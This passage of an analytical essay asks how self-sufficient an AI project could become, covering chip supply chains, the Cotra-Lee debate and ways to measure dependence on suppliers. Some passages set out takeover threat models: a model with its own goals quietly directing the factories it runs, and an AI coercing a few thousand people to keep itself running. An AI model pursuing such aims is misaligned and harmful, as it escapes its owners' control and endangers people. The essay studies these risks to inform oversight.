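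ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercially available chips. China should need less time, because it is copying an existing machine. Former ASML engineers built China's prototype, some of them under false names, and Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. The team took parts from old ASML machines and used components from Nikon and Canon. It struggled most with the optics, because it couldn't get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML.

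Later announcements are harder to judge. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source and claimed that 90% of its parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026) reports that mass production is still three to five years away. When foundries began mass production with ASML's machines, the light sources produced about 250 watts, more than sixteen times as much. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, said that publicising prototypes can attract funding. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that a month after Langdao Silex's announcement another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million for its own light source, which its founder says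 is already good enough for inspecting chips.

Chinese DUV machines are closer to use. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun making immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The article's unnamed source says the machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts ASML's output at 130 a year.

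The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted a month earlier that China would reach commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, because these five machines still need testing and aren't commercial scale, though *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats them as an embarrassment for the group. Simpler "dry" machines are further along. Their Shanghai maker, SMEE, claims that they have processed more than 10 million wafers in commercial factories, according to *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

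China is therefore most self-sufficient in the oldest equipment, which matters least for AI. A project cut off from its suppliers would probably also replace the oldest equipment first. It could replace its suppliers sooner if it accepted worse chips, but it would then have to outgrow rivals still buying the best ones.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona plants are an easier case, because TSMC already knew how to make the chips and could buy every machine it needed. It announced the first plant in May 2020 and began mass production there at the end of 2024. By then the plan had grown from one plant for $12 billion to three for $65 billion. In March 2025 TSMC raised the total to $165 billion, for six chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre.

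In 2023 TSMC blamed a delay at its Arizona plant on a shortage of workers who could install its specialised equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. A year later, about half of its 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. It had also sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training. The plant then reportedly got slightly more working chips from each wafer than similar plants in Taiwan. Its chips cost 5% to 20% more, according to AMD's chief executive. When the plant made its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, packaging still had to take place in Taiwan.

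The know-how could evidently be transferred, but much of it moved with people whose employer wanted the transfer to happen. A project trying to replace TSMC against its will would have neither those people nor their employer's cooperation.

### Can an AI developer build its own chip factory?

Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, wants to try making his own chips. In January 2026 he told Tesla's investors that the company would need a very large factory, the Terafab, to make processors and memory and package them together, because he thought chip supply would otherwise hold Tesla back in three or four years. In March he presented the factory as a joint project with SpaceX, which had by then bought xAI, and Intel joined in April. He has talked of starting with 100,000 wafers a month, well above SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's entire advanced capacity.

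Such a factory would reduce xAI's dependence on TSMC, but it would need the same kinds of machines as TSMC. Suppose each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and each machine can do 100,000 exposures a month. The factory would then need 20 EUV machines, nearly a quarter of what ASML expects to make in 2027. Musk would compete for them with TSMC, Samsung, the memory makers and his own partner Intel.

Huawei may be closer to having its own factories. It trains AI models and designs chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that it is adding two dedicated plants, though it isn't clear who owns them. If these plants succeed, that will be partly because China's government has organised a whole industry around the effort. An ordinary company trying to do the same would have to pay for much of that itself.

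### What would AI have to take over?

All these efforts depend on scarce human experts. Ajeya Cotra has tried to forecast when AI could do without them. In January 2026, she proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they rely on, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

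The AIs would first have to keep themselves running by repairing power lines and buildings and replacing worn-out chips. They could make some extra copies of themselves by improving their software. To grow further, they would have to run the whole supply chain, from mining quartz to building power stations. They would also need new technology as they used up the materials and energy sources that are easiest to get.

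If people still ran the power stations, even an AI capable of running them might not be able to build the necessary robots before the electricity failed. Cotra nevertheless expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay the AI industry's automation by no more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough. She thinks AI companies could try to take over the work of any suppliers that were slow to automate.

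In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path into three milestones, each defined by what would happen if people or AIs stopped working:

- *Adequacy* comes when AIs can make at least some progress without people.
- *Parity* comes when losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy* comes when the work would go better without people.

Chess has passed the last of these, since a human partner now only hinders a computer. The table gives made-up figures for a field that produces 100 units a year with people and AIs working together.

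| Milestone | Output without people | Output without AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet adequate | 0 | 30 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 20 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

AI can be very useful in an area of work long before it can replace the people who do that work. Modern farms, for example, would lose most of their harvest without machines, but they still need people to produce any harvest at all.

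Cotra applies the milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, factory equipment, power and everything else needed to make and run AI. She thinks AI will be adequate at research within a couple of years, if it isn't already. Parity could follow about two years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting AIs to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

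Her research milestones resemble the software explosion discussed earlier, and a project could reach them inside its own offices. To reach the production milestones, it would have to own many factories or persuade factory owners to automate.

### Robot hands and repair

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects this to take much longer. When Cotra and Lee debated her forecast in June 2026, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

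Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee replied that no current robot can handle objects as well as a human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply the right amount of force. He also thought cost and durability matter as much as skill. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when cut.

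Lee's caution comes partly from reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a maker of delivery robots that drove along pavements at four miles an hour, and concluded that the robots would soon be everywhere. They still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no great breakthrough. But he also conceded that huge numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

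The timeline depends heavily on how many robots are needed. Cotra mentioned that perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots are produced a year. If production doubled every year, factories would have made about 5 million after nine years, which might be enough for the "millions of bodies" she thought an AI population would need. Lee had in mind 100 million to a billion. Reaching the lower figure would take more than 13 years if production doubled annually, or about nine if it tripled. So on Lee's numbers, Cotra's ten-year forecast would hold only if production grew considerably faster than doubling every year, starting now, and the robots were already good enough to count toward the total.

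Cotra thought a superintelligent AI might develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, much as Yudkowsky imagined, so her forecast doesn't depend entirely on humanoid robots. Lee accepted that a sufficiently smart AI would probably find something, but thought it might take decades.

### Unwritten know-how

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

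Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that future AIs may also learn well enough to start out bad at the work and improve by trial and error. China's prototype supports Lee's view of how much the experts matter, and the Arizona plants suggest that experts can pass on their knowledge within a few years when they are available to teach it.

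Even if Cotra is right, a single project might not benefit. As Hanson noted, manufacturers may prefer to keep their methods secret, and TSMC and ASML could train a rented AI on their own records and keep what it learned. A project without their cooperation would have to recruit their engineers, steal their data or rediscover what they know by experiment. Chipmaking experiments are slow because a single wafer spends months in a factory.

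### Scattered tasks and the incentive to automate

Many necessary jobs are also far from any chip factory. Lee mentioned miners, loggers and people who climb telephone poles to replace cables. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there to do the rest. He thought people would remain in many such places for a long time, because pairing a specialised robot with a person is usually cheaper than building a robot that can do everything.

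Cotra expected general-purpose robots to take over many of these jobs at about the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing. The comparison is reasonable for the skills involved, but robots would take longer to deploy. Anyone with an internet connection can use a language model the day it can write code, whereas someone has to build each robot and transport it to the mine.

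The two also disagreed about whether anyone would profit from automating the last jobs. Lee doubted that a chip factory would run much faster without people, so its owner might save little more than wages. Cotra replied that the larger profit would come from building more factories to relieve the shortage at TSMC. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that expertise is the bottleneck and that most routine tasks in the factories are already automated. The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that companies further up the supply chain may have even less reason to automate.

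Cotra seems right about the companies closest to AI, which have more orders than they can fill. Lee's objection is stronger for suppliers of screws or ore, because AI developers are a small part of their market. Self-sufficiency requires all of these inputs, so the slowest supplier to automate could determine when a project achieves it. A rich enough AI project could still pay for the automation itself, starting with the inputs it was most likely to run out of.

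### How fast could robot factories multiply?

If AI and robots could do all this work, industry might begin to grow very fast, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call an industrial explosion. Their paper *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the number of robots and factories doubles about once a year using roughly today's physical technology. In the third, very small machines copy themselves in days or weeks. The estimate of days or weeks is based on how costs fall as an industry gains experience and on how quickly living things reproduce.

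Lee would accept part of the first stage. He thought people wearing cameras and earpieces could follow an AI's instructions at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hoped people would refuse.

A simple calculation, which is not Davidson and Hadshar's, makes the yearly doubling easier to judge. Let T be the number of years that a set of robots and factories takes to produce a copy of itself, and let L be the number of years before it wears out. Then

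yearly growth = 1/T − 1/L.

If T is one year and the equipment lasts ten, growth is 90% a year and the stock doubles in about 13 months. If the equipment lasts two years, growth falls to 50% and doubling takes about 20 months. If it lasts only one year, the robots spend all their time replacing themselves and their number never grows. The repair problem that worries Lee could therefore slow an industrial explosion a great deal, or prevent it.

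Even if a project doubled its industry every year, the rest of the world would have time to respond. If it began with a thousandth of the world's industry, it would need about ten years to match everyone else's, assuming theirs grew by 3% a year. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take about four and a half years. During either period, rivals could build robots too, and governments would see the mines and factories spreading.

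### Would one project own it all?

AI could become self-sufficient across several projects rather than within one. Suppose one company's AI runs mines, another's runs chip factories and a third's runs power stations. None of the companies needs people, but each still needs the other two. If they trade with one another and with everyone else, they grow together in a global takeoff. Hanson had this possibility in mind when he wrote that different groups might automate different stages of production.

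Cotra expects fast automation because she expects AI companies, foundries and equipment makers each to race to automate their own work. TSMC could then have almost no employees and still sell chips to several rival developers. Those developers would depend on TSMC as much as they do now.

A developer could buy its suppliers instead of replacing them, which would be much quicker and would bring their staff and records inside. But governments might not allow it. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion in 2020, but gave up in 2022 after regulators in several countries objected. Even a developer that bought ASML would still need most of ASML's 5,100 suppliers.

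Separate ownership may protect the world less than it appears to, though. If the mines, factories and power stations all ran on copies of one developer's model, that developer might be able to direct them all, and so might the model if it had its own goals. The legal owners might not find out until the machines stopped following their instructions. Suppliers could reduce this danger by using models from several developers and keeping enough skilled people to run their plants without AI, but they would give up some of the savings from automation.

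## How can a project's self-sufficiency be measured?

Suppliers deciding how many skilled people to keep would want to know how close their biggest customers are to managing without them, and so would governments. Economists and engineers have several ways to measure self-sufficiency, mostly developed for other purposes, but nobody seems to have applied them systematically to AI developers. The choice of measure matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same two companies in opposite orders. Below, "the project" means a single company unless otherwise stated.

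### How much of its sales does a company earn by its own work?

Adelman (1955), in *Concept and Statistical Measurement of Vertical Integration*, proposed dividing a firm's income by its sales. Income here means wages, interest, profit before tax and depreciation (the value that the firm's equipment loses each year). It roughly equals what is left of sales after the firm has paid other firms for goods and services, so

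value added ÷ sales = (sales − purchases) ÷ sales.

Suppose a mine sells ore to a manufacturer for $1, the manufacturer sells a product to a shop for $2, and the shop sells it for $3. If the mine buys nothing, the three firms' ratios of value added to sales are 1, 0.5 and 0.33. If the manufacturer then buys the mine, its ratio doubles to 1. If it buys the shop instead, its ratio rises only to 0.67, although it has still taken over one stage. Adelman called this a serious limitation, since the ratio depends on how close a firm is to raw materials as well as on how much it does for itself.

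The ratio can even be negative for a young AI developer. If a developer sells $100 million of services, rents $150 million of computing and pays its staff $30 million, its value added is −$50 million and its ratio is −0.5. Anthropic's computing bill was twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. If it bought all that computing from others, its ratio rose from at most −1 to at most 0.45. Most of that rise came from higher sales, and Anthropic still depended on cloud companies and on TSMC.

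High profits distort the ratio in the other direction. Nvidia's operating profit alone is about 67% of its sales, so it would score at least 0.67, which is high for a company that owns no chip factory. SK hynix's ratio must have jumped when memory prices rose, even if the company did the same work as before. Adelman knew volatile profits were a problem, and for some comparisons he chose 1949, when prices were relatively settled.

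The ratio also depends on whether a developer rents or owns its chips, because rent is a payment to an outsider, while depreciation counts as the firm's own income. A developer that stops renting chips for $30 million a year, and instead buys them for $100 million and writes off $25 million a year, will look more self-sufficient even though the same foundry made the chips in both cases. Similarly, a firm that stops paying patent royalties and hires its own researchers raises its ratio. Published discoveries cost nothing, so they never appear in the ratio, however much a developer relies on them.

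Adelman's alternative was the ratio of inventory to sales. A firm that runs more successive stages of production usually holds more half-finished goods. This ratio avoids the bias towards mines, but no particular value indicates complete self-sufficiency. It would be of little use for measuring a software company, though it would rise if an AI developer opened its own chip factory, where wafers spend months in production. A stockpile of finished chips would also raise it, which is one reason to count only goods still in process, as Adelman suggested.

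### What do the suppliers buy?

A developer also depends on whatever its suppliers must buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis to count purchases along the whole supply chain. The analysis starts from direct requirements, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis defines as an industry's inputs in proportion to its output.

Imagine an economy that consists of one project and everybody else. Each dollar of the project's output uses 10 cents of its own output and 60 cents of other people's. Each dollar of other people's output uses 5 cents of the project's and 40 cents of their own. If the project is to deliver one dollar's worth to final customers, its total output x and the others' output y must satisfy

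x = 1 + 0.1x + 0.05y
y = 0.6x + 0.4y.

The second equation gives y = x. Putting that into the first gives x = 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and y is the same. The project's direct need for 60 cents of outside output has become a total need for $1.18. With many industries, the calculation is

x = (I − A)^(−1) d,

where A is the table of direct requirements, I is the identity matrix and d lists the deliveries to final customers.

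A dollar's worth of goods can need $1.18 of outside output because the total counts a memory chip twice, once when the memory maker sells it and again as part of the price of a server. According to a later note in *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. I-O Accounts* (Planting and Horowitz 2006), BEA stopped calling these figures "multipliers" in 2009 because they are based on gross output and differ from the multipliers that economists use for government spending.

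Counting only the value that each side adds removes the double counting. In the example, the project adds 30 cents to each dollar of its output, and the others add 55 cents to each dollar of theirs. Multiplying both by 1.18 gives 35 cents and 65 cents, which add up to the dollar the customer paid. So a little over a third of the final value comes from inside the project.

Official input-output tables would need some changes before they could describe an AI developer. They count chips that a company buys for its own data centre as investment and leave them out of the table of direct requirements, but they count rented computing as an ordinary input. They also describe whole industries. BEA (2018) calculates its published tables partly on the assumption that everything an industry makes takes the same mix of inputs, which would treat an AI processor and a washing machine chip as needing the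 same mix.

A more basic problem is that money doesn't measure how hard something is to replace. The mirrors in a lithography machine would account for a tiny fraction of a cent in each dollar of AI services, but nobody could make the machine without them. Input-output analysis is better suited to a country that wants to know how much of its AI industry's value comes from abroad than to a company that fears losing one part.

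### Could it build a copy of itself?

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and build more of itself from lunar soil. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) gives the study's test for whether such a factory needs help. Take every machine apart and ask whether the factory could make each of the pieces. The closure ratio is the fraction it can supply:

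closure ratio = 1 − (mass of outside supplies ÷ mass of all inputs needed for a copy).

If a copy takes 100 tons of inputs and 4 tons come from Earth, closure is 96%. Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves had estimated closure of 90% to 96%. The team called the inputs that still had to come from Earth "vitamin parts", such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics.

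Weight is a poor unit for measuring an AI project's self-sufficiency. It was a sensible unit for NASA because sending a ton to the Moon costs a great deal whatever the ton consists of. But a company that makes everything in a 1,000-ton data centre except 10 tons of chips has a closure ratio of 99%, and it still depends on the chip maker as much as Yudkowsky's machine, which made 99% of itself, depended on whoever supplied the rest.

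The last few per cent can also be by far the most expensive. The NASA team worked out how much soil the factory would have to process. For an element n, let O be its share of the finished machine, I its share of the soil and E the fraction that the factory manages to extract. The soil needed per kilogram of machine is

R = O ÷ (E × I).

Suppose a machine is 99% a common element and 1% a rare one, and extraction is perfect. If the common element makes up half the soil and the rare one 0.01%, each kilogram of machine requires about 2 kilograms of soil for the common element and 100 kilograms for the rare one. Processing 2 kilograms gives slightly more than 99% closure, and reaching 100% takes fifty times as much soil.

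The study's own designs showed the same pattern. All of them passed 90% closure after processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Reaching 100% took 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for a factory designed around 18 elements, and 2,984 for one that used 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and import the rest. A project that had to reach 100% would do much better to redesign its machines to need fewer materials, even if they worked less well.

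Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same study, also considered how many kinds of parts a self-copying factory would need. Making a part takes tools, and the tools have parts of their own. If each part needs at least one new kind of part on average, the list never ends. If it needs m new kinds, with m below 1, a factory that starts with n kinds ends up with

n + nm + nm² + … = n/(1 − m).

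A thousand kinds of parts become 5,000 if m is 0.8 and 50,000 if m is 0.98. Human industry as a whole evidently makes all its own parts, but according to the paper, nobody knows the smallest set of machines that could do the same.

Three further questions from the study would improve any measure of self-sufficiency: whether the factory can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of them, and whether it can make them fast enough. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, it would do quite well on the first question, since it could still produce AI processors. It would do badly on quantity and speed, since its output would be around 1% of Nvidia's.

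The NASA team also treated energy and information as things a factory might have to import. Its lunar factory could have taken instructions from people or computers on Earth while digging up its own materials. An AI developer is closer to the opposite case, because it may soon be able to supply most of its own instructions but makes almost none of its own equipment.

### Which missing input would stop it for longest?

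Because a tiny input can stop everything, a list is often more useful than an average. For each essential input, the list would give the number of suppliers, how many months the project's stock would last and how many months it would take to find or build a replacement. The gap is

gap = replacement time − stock.

The table describes an invented project that runs its own chip factory.

| Input | Share of spending | Suppliers | Stock (months) | Replacement time (months) | Gap (months) |
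|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and cooling | 30% | 20 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Electricity | 20% | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory | 45% | 3 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Spare parts for EUV machines | 5% | 1 | 6 | 120 | 114 |

The average gap, weighted by spending, is about a year. But if the maker of the EUV machines stopped sending spare parts, the factory would start to lose machines after six months and could wait nine and a half years for replacements. An owner who looked only at the average might pay for a second source of memory and overlook the spare parts.

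Counting the company names in a list like this can be misleading because competing suppliers may share a supplier of their own, so the list has to go back several stages. Having only one supplier isn't always serious. A company may buy a specially shaped bracket from a single workshop just because nobody else has bothered to make it. The replacement time is the most important number in the list and also the least certain, since it depends on how good the project's engineers and AI are. A project in the middle of a takeoff might cut a replacement time from 120 months to 20, and its suppliers would probably still be using the old estimate.

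### How much growth survives a cut-off?

One could also ask directly what would happen if outside supply stopped. Let the share of growth that a project keeps after m months be

growth kept = added capability without outside supply ÷ added capability with it.

One month, one year and five years without outside inputs are useful points to check. A project that fails within a month probably lacks electricity or access to its computers. One that lasts a year but not five may be relying on its stock of chips.

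Suppose, for illustration, that a developer owns its chips and can still get electricity, but receives no new hardware. If 9% of its chips fail each year, it has about 62% of them left after five years (0.91⁵). If its software also becomes three times as efficient each year, its effective computing still grows by a factor of 2.73 a year (0.91 × 3), reaching about 7.5 times its starting level after two years.

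| Time after the cut-off | Chips left | Effective computing | With normal deliveries | Growth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99% | 1.09 times | 1.16 times | 54% |
| 12 months | 91% | 2.7 times | 6 times | 35% |
| 60 months | 62% | 152 times | 7,776 times | 2% |

In the last row, the developer has kept only 2% of the growth it would have had, which could be reassuring because rivals with normal deliveries would be far ahead of it. But it has also become about 150 times more capable than it was, which could be alarming, and if the whole world had lost its chip factories at once, there might be no such rivals.

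The software assumption matters much more than the rate at which chips fail. With 9% annual losses, software has to improve by only about 10% a year to keep effective computing from falling. But it is a lot to expect software efficiency to triple every year for five years without new hardware, particularly if researchers need more chips for their experiments. If the growth rate of software halved each year, efficiency would rise threefold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Effective computing would peak at about 5.4 times its starting level after four years and then shrink.

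The test also has to specify which inputs the developer loses. If it loses electricity, it keeps nothing. If it loses access to other people's research, its software will probably improve more slowly. A developer that rents its computers may lose nothing when deliveries of new chips stop, but everything if the computers' owner cuts off its access.

### How fast do AI chips actually fail?

Most measured failure rates count interrupted training runs instead of dead processors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained a large language model, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 processors. Problems with the processors caused 58.7% of them. If each of those problems had permanently destroyed a different processor, about 10% of the processors would have died in a year at that rate. That is close to the assumed 9%, but it is almost certainly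 too high, because a processor can cause an interruption and work again afterward.

Meta's later results look better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 processors with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The processors and their memory caused a little under a third of these. With eight processors in a server, that is about 3% of processors a year, or 5% counting every fault in a category of connected devices that included some processors.

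Even these figures don't measure how many chips died. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven machines, so counting interruptions can overstate the number of faulty machines several times over. The count may also miss dead chips, because Meta removed suspect processors quickly, and some of those may have been beyond repair without ever interrupting this job.

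The best long record of processor failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its processors, of which 4,220 had at least one failure of two kinds. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these as the two main errors that could lead to replacement: loss of contact with the host computer, and an error in two bits of memory at once. About 22% of the processors had a serious failure. Spread over seven years, this is about 3.5% a year, though the true rate is probably higher because some processors did not serve the whole time.

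Cooling strongly affected how long Titan's processors lasted. Fans blew cold air in from the bottom of each cabinet, and processors at the top failed more often. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the published survival curves for the bottom section, which was the coolest. More than 95% of the processors there survived for three years. After six years, more than 90% survived in that section's best positions and a little over 60% in its worst. Average losses within this one part of one machine therefore ranged from less than 2% a year to about 8%, depending on position.

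Goedecke traced the popular claim that AI chips last three years at most to an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google employee, which is very weak evidence. Fortune (2025), by contrast, reported that eight-year-old Google TPUs were running at full utilisation. Goedecke also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which came out in 2020. Companies that sell computing benefit from saying that their chips last, but they are at least describing equipment they run.

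Newer chips may not last as long. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that Nvidia's H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as the A100. Researchers also disagree about which parts are weakest. Memory was the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's recent job, but *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) found memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the processor. That study covered two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, and estimated that to cope with failures, large systems would need 5% to 20% more machines than they use.

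Companies often retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when electricity is scarce, an owner can earn more by giving the power to a newer chip that does more computation with it. A project cut off from new chips would not have this reason to retire old ones, so accounting lives of a few years are a bad guide to how long it could keep running. Its engineers would run every old chip they could power and use parts from broken servers to repair others.

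Better software can also make up for failures. When a training job needs every processor, one fault stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 processors would have a failure every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. They changed the system so that most processors continue while a small group recovers, and estimate that this raises the useful share to 80%. At that scale, the improvement would make up for about six years of losing 9% of chips a year, though a developer can make this change only once.

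### How many people does it need?

Ajeya Cotra has suggested counting the people whom AI systems still need. In her discussion with Timothy B. Lee, she asked how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. She didn't know, but guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population. She wants somebody to map the whole production chain, work out what people and robots each do in it, and track the number of people needed as it falls.

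Cotra thinks it matters a lot whether the number of people an AI needs is a million, 10,000 or 1,000. An AI trying to take over the world could hardly coerce tens of millions of skilled workers, but if it needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might get by with a few prisoners or willing helpers. She expects a milestone like this to be more useful to policymakers than complete self-sufficiency, which would come later. How much those people have to know also matters, because people who can follow instructions through an earpiece are much easier to replace than people who know how to repair a lithography machine.

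Input-output tables can give a rough first estimate of self-sufficiency. In the example with two sectors, suppose the project employs one person for each $1 million of output and other firms employ five. Delivering $1 million to customers then takes about seven people, of whom only about 1.2 work for the project. Counting staff in a single building misses the other firms' workers. Freitas and Zachary describe a factory that Japan's Fujitsu Fanuc planned in 1980, where robots would make robots with only 100 supervisors in the first year. The company expected the factory to grow within five years to 200 people, less than a tenth as many as an ordinary factory with the same output would employ. The factory would still need people elsewhere to make its steel and electronics.

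An employment count would probably be too high in some ways, because many workers do things that a project could skip in an emergency. It could also be too low. If 10,000 technicians keep the machines running and everyone else has died, somebody still has to grow the technicians' food and treat them when they are ill. The number of people needed also depends on the time period. Keeping today's data centres running for a month would take far fewer people than replacing all their chips over ten years.

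Cotra's count also includes both a developer's own engineers and its suppliers' workers without distinguishing between them, since an AI that needs either group is not self-sufficient. Although this makes the count a good measure of how much AI depends on humanity, it is a poor measure of how much one company depends on another.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) instead uses a checklist of 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without people, such as self-repair, spare parts and a lasting energy supply. It rates the difficulty of each with full human help, remote help or no help. Separating hands-on help from remote help is useful, but the ratings aren't, because they came from asking language models. The paper's estimate that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century deserves little weight for the same reason. Yamakawa also drew up much of the list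 in conversation with ChatGPT, and it includes three kinds of ethical ability, which a machine wouldn't need to copy itself.

### How much of its progress is its own?

All these measures mostly concern goods and labour. To measure dependence on discoveries, one needs the inside share, the fraction of the progress a project uses that it produces itself. Suppose a developer's latest system gets eight times as much done per dollar as the previous one, which is three doublings. If one doubling came from the developer's own research, one from published papers and one from better chips that it bought,

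inside share = own doublings ÷ all doublings = 1/3.

Credit can rarely be divided so neatly. A published idea may be useless until the developer's engineers get it working on thousands of chips. A developer may also rediscover a rival's secret, which counts as its own progress even though it puts the developer no further ahead. The inside share also measures only what a project does now, so it may understate what the project could do without outside help. A laboratory that reads everyone else's papers might be able to make most of the same discoveries itself, but later.

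### Two invented developers

Two hypothetical companies, each with $10 billion in sales, show how the measures can give conflicting results. Renter owns no hardware. It pays $5 billion to three cloud companies and other suppliers, pays its staff $2 billion and makes a profit of $3 billion. Builder designs its own processors and owns its data centres. It pays $2.5 billion for electricity and other running costs, pays its staff $2.5 billion and makes a profit of $1 billion. The remaining $4 billion is depreciation on chips and buildings that other companies made for it. For the cut-off test, Builder has the same rates of growth and chip failure as the developer in the earlier example.

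| Measure | Renter | Builder | More self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added over sales | 0.50 | 0.75 | Builder |
| The same, with depreciation counted as a purchase | 0.50 | 0.35 | Renter |
| Closure ratio by weight | 0% | 0% | neither |
| Direct sole suppliers that would take over two years to replace | 0 | 1 (its foundry) | Renter |
| Growth kept after 1, 12 and 60 months without suppliers, except for electricity | 0%, 0%, 0% | 54%, 35%, 2% | Builder |
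| People needed to keep making and running its AI | tens of millions | tens of millions | neither |
| Inside share of progress | 60% | 30% | Renter |

The first two rows use the same accounts but rank the companies in opposite orders. Adelman's method treats depreciation as Builder's own income, but most of that money went to a foundry, memory makers and construction firms. An input-output table that included equipment would count that money as payment for outside work.

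Renter looks safer than Builder in the row on sole suppliers because it can move between three cloud companies, but all three probably buy chips from Builder's foundry. Renter's zeros in the cut-off test are based on the assumption that the cloud companies shut it out. If they kept their contracts and only deliveries of new chips stopped, Renter might do as well as Builder for a year or more. It could even do better, because its higher inside share means it relies less on outsiders to improve its software.

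Adding the rows into an overall score would make little sense. A government worried that one of these companies might suddenly pull ahead on the chips it already uses should probably watch Renter, at least if Renter's feedback gain is high enough to make an inside share of 60% self-sustaining. A cloud company that wants to know if it could stop a dangerous customer should worry more about Builder, which it can't switch off.

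### What would we need to know?

| Question | Best measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How much of its revenue passes to suppliers? | Value added over sales | Full accounts for private developers, and separate accounts for AI inside companies such as Google |
| How much does it rely on suppliers' suppliers or on other countries? | Input-output requirements | Tables that separate AI chips from other chips and include equipment |
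| Could its machines build more machines? | Closure ratio, by kind of part | A complete list of the parts and tools in the chip supply chain |
| Who could stop it? | List of sole suppliers and gaps | Stocks of spare parts, and suppliers several stages back |
| How long could it continue if they did? | Cut-off test | Permanent chip failures, and how fast software improves on fixed hardware |
| Could AI survive without people? | Count of people needed | A map of who does what, from mines to data centres |
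| Could its own research feed itself? | Inside share of progress | Records of where each improvement came from |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Meta, Google and the cloud companies must know how many processors they throw away each year and how old the processors were. They mostly publish how often failures interrupt their work, because their engineers are trying to reduce those interruptions. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), another study from Meta, also focuses on how long servers and jobs run before something fails. Publishing a yearly count of dead processors by model and age would reveal few secrets and would make the cut-off test much more reliable.

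Other information is more sensitive. A published list of every irreplaceable part and each company's stock of it would be very useful to a hostile government or to an AI planning to operate without people. Companies could give such a list to a regulator in confidence. Even then, the inside share may be hard to find out, because a developer that had begun to make most of its own discoveries would have good commercial reasons not to disclose it.
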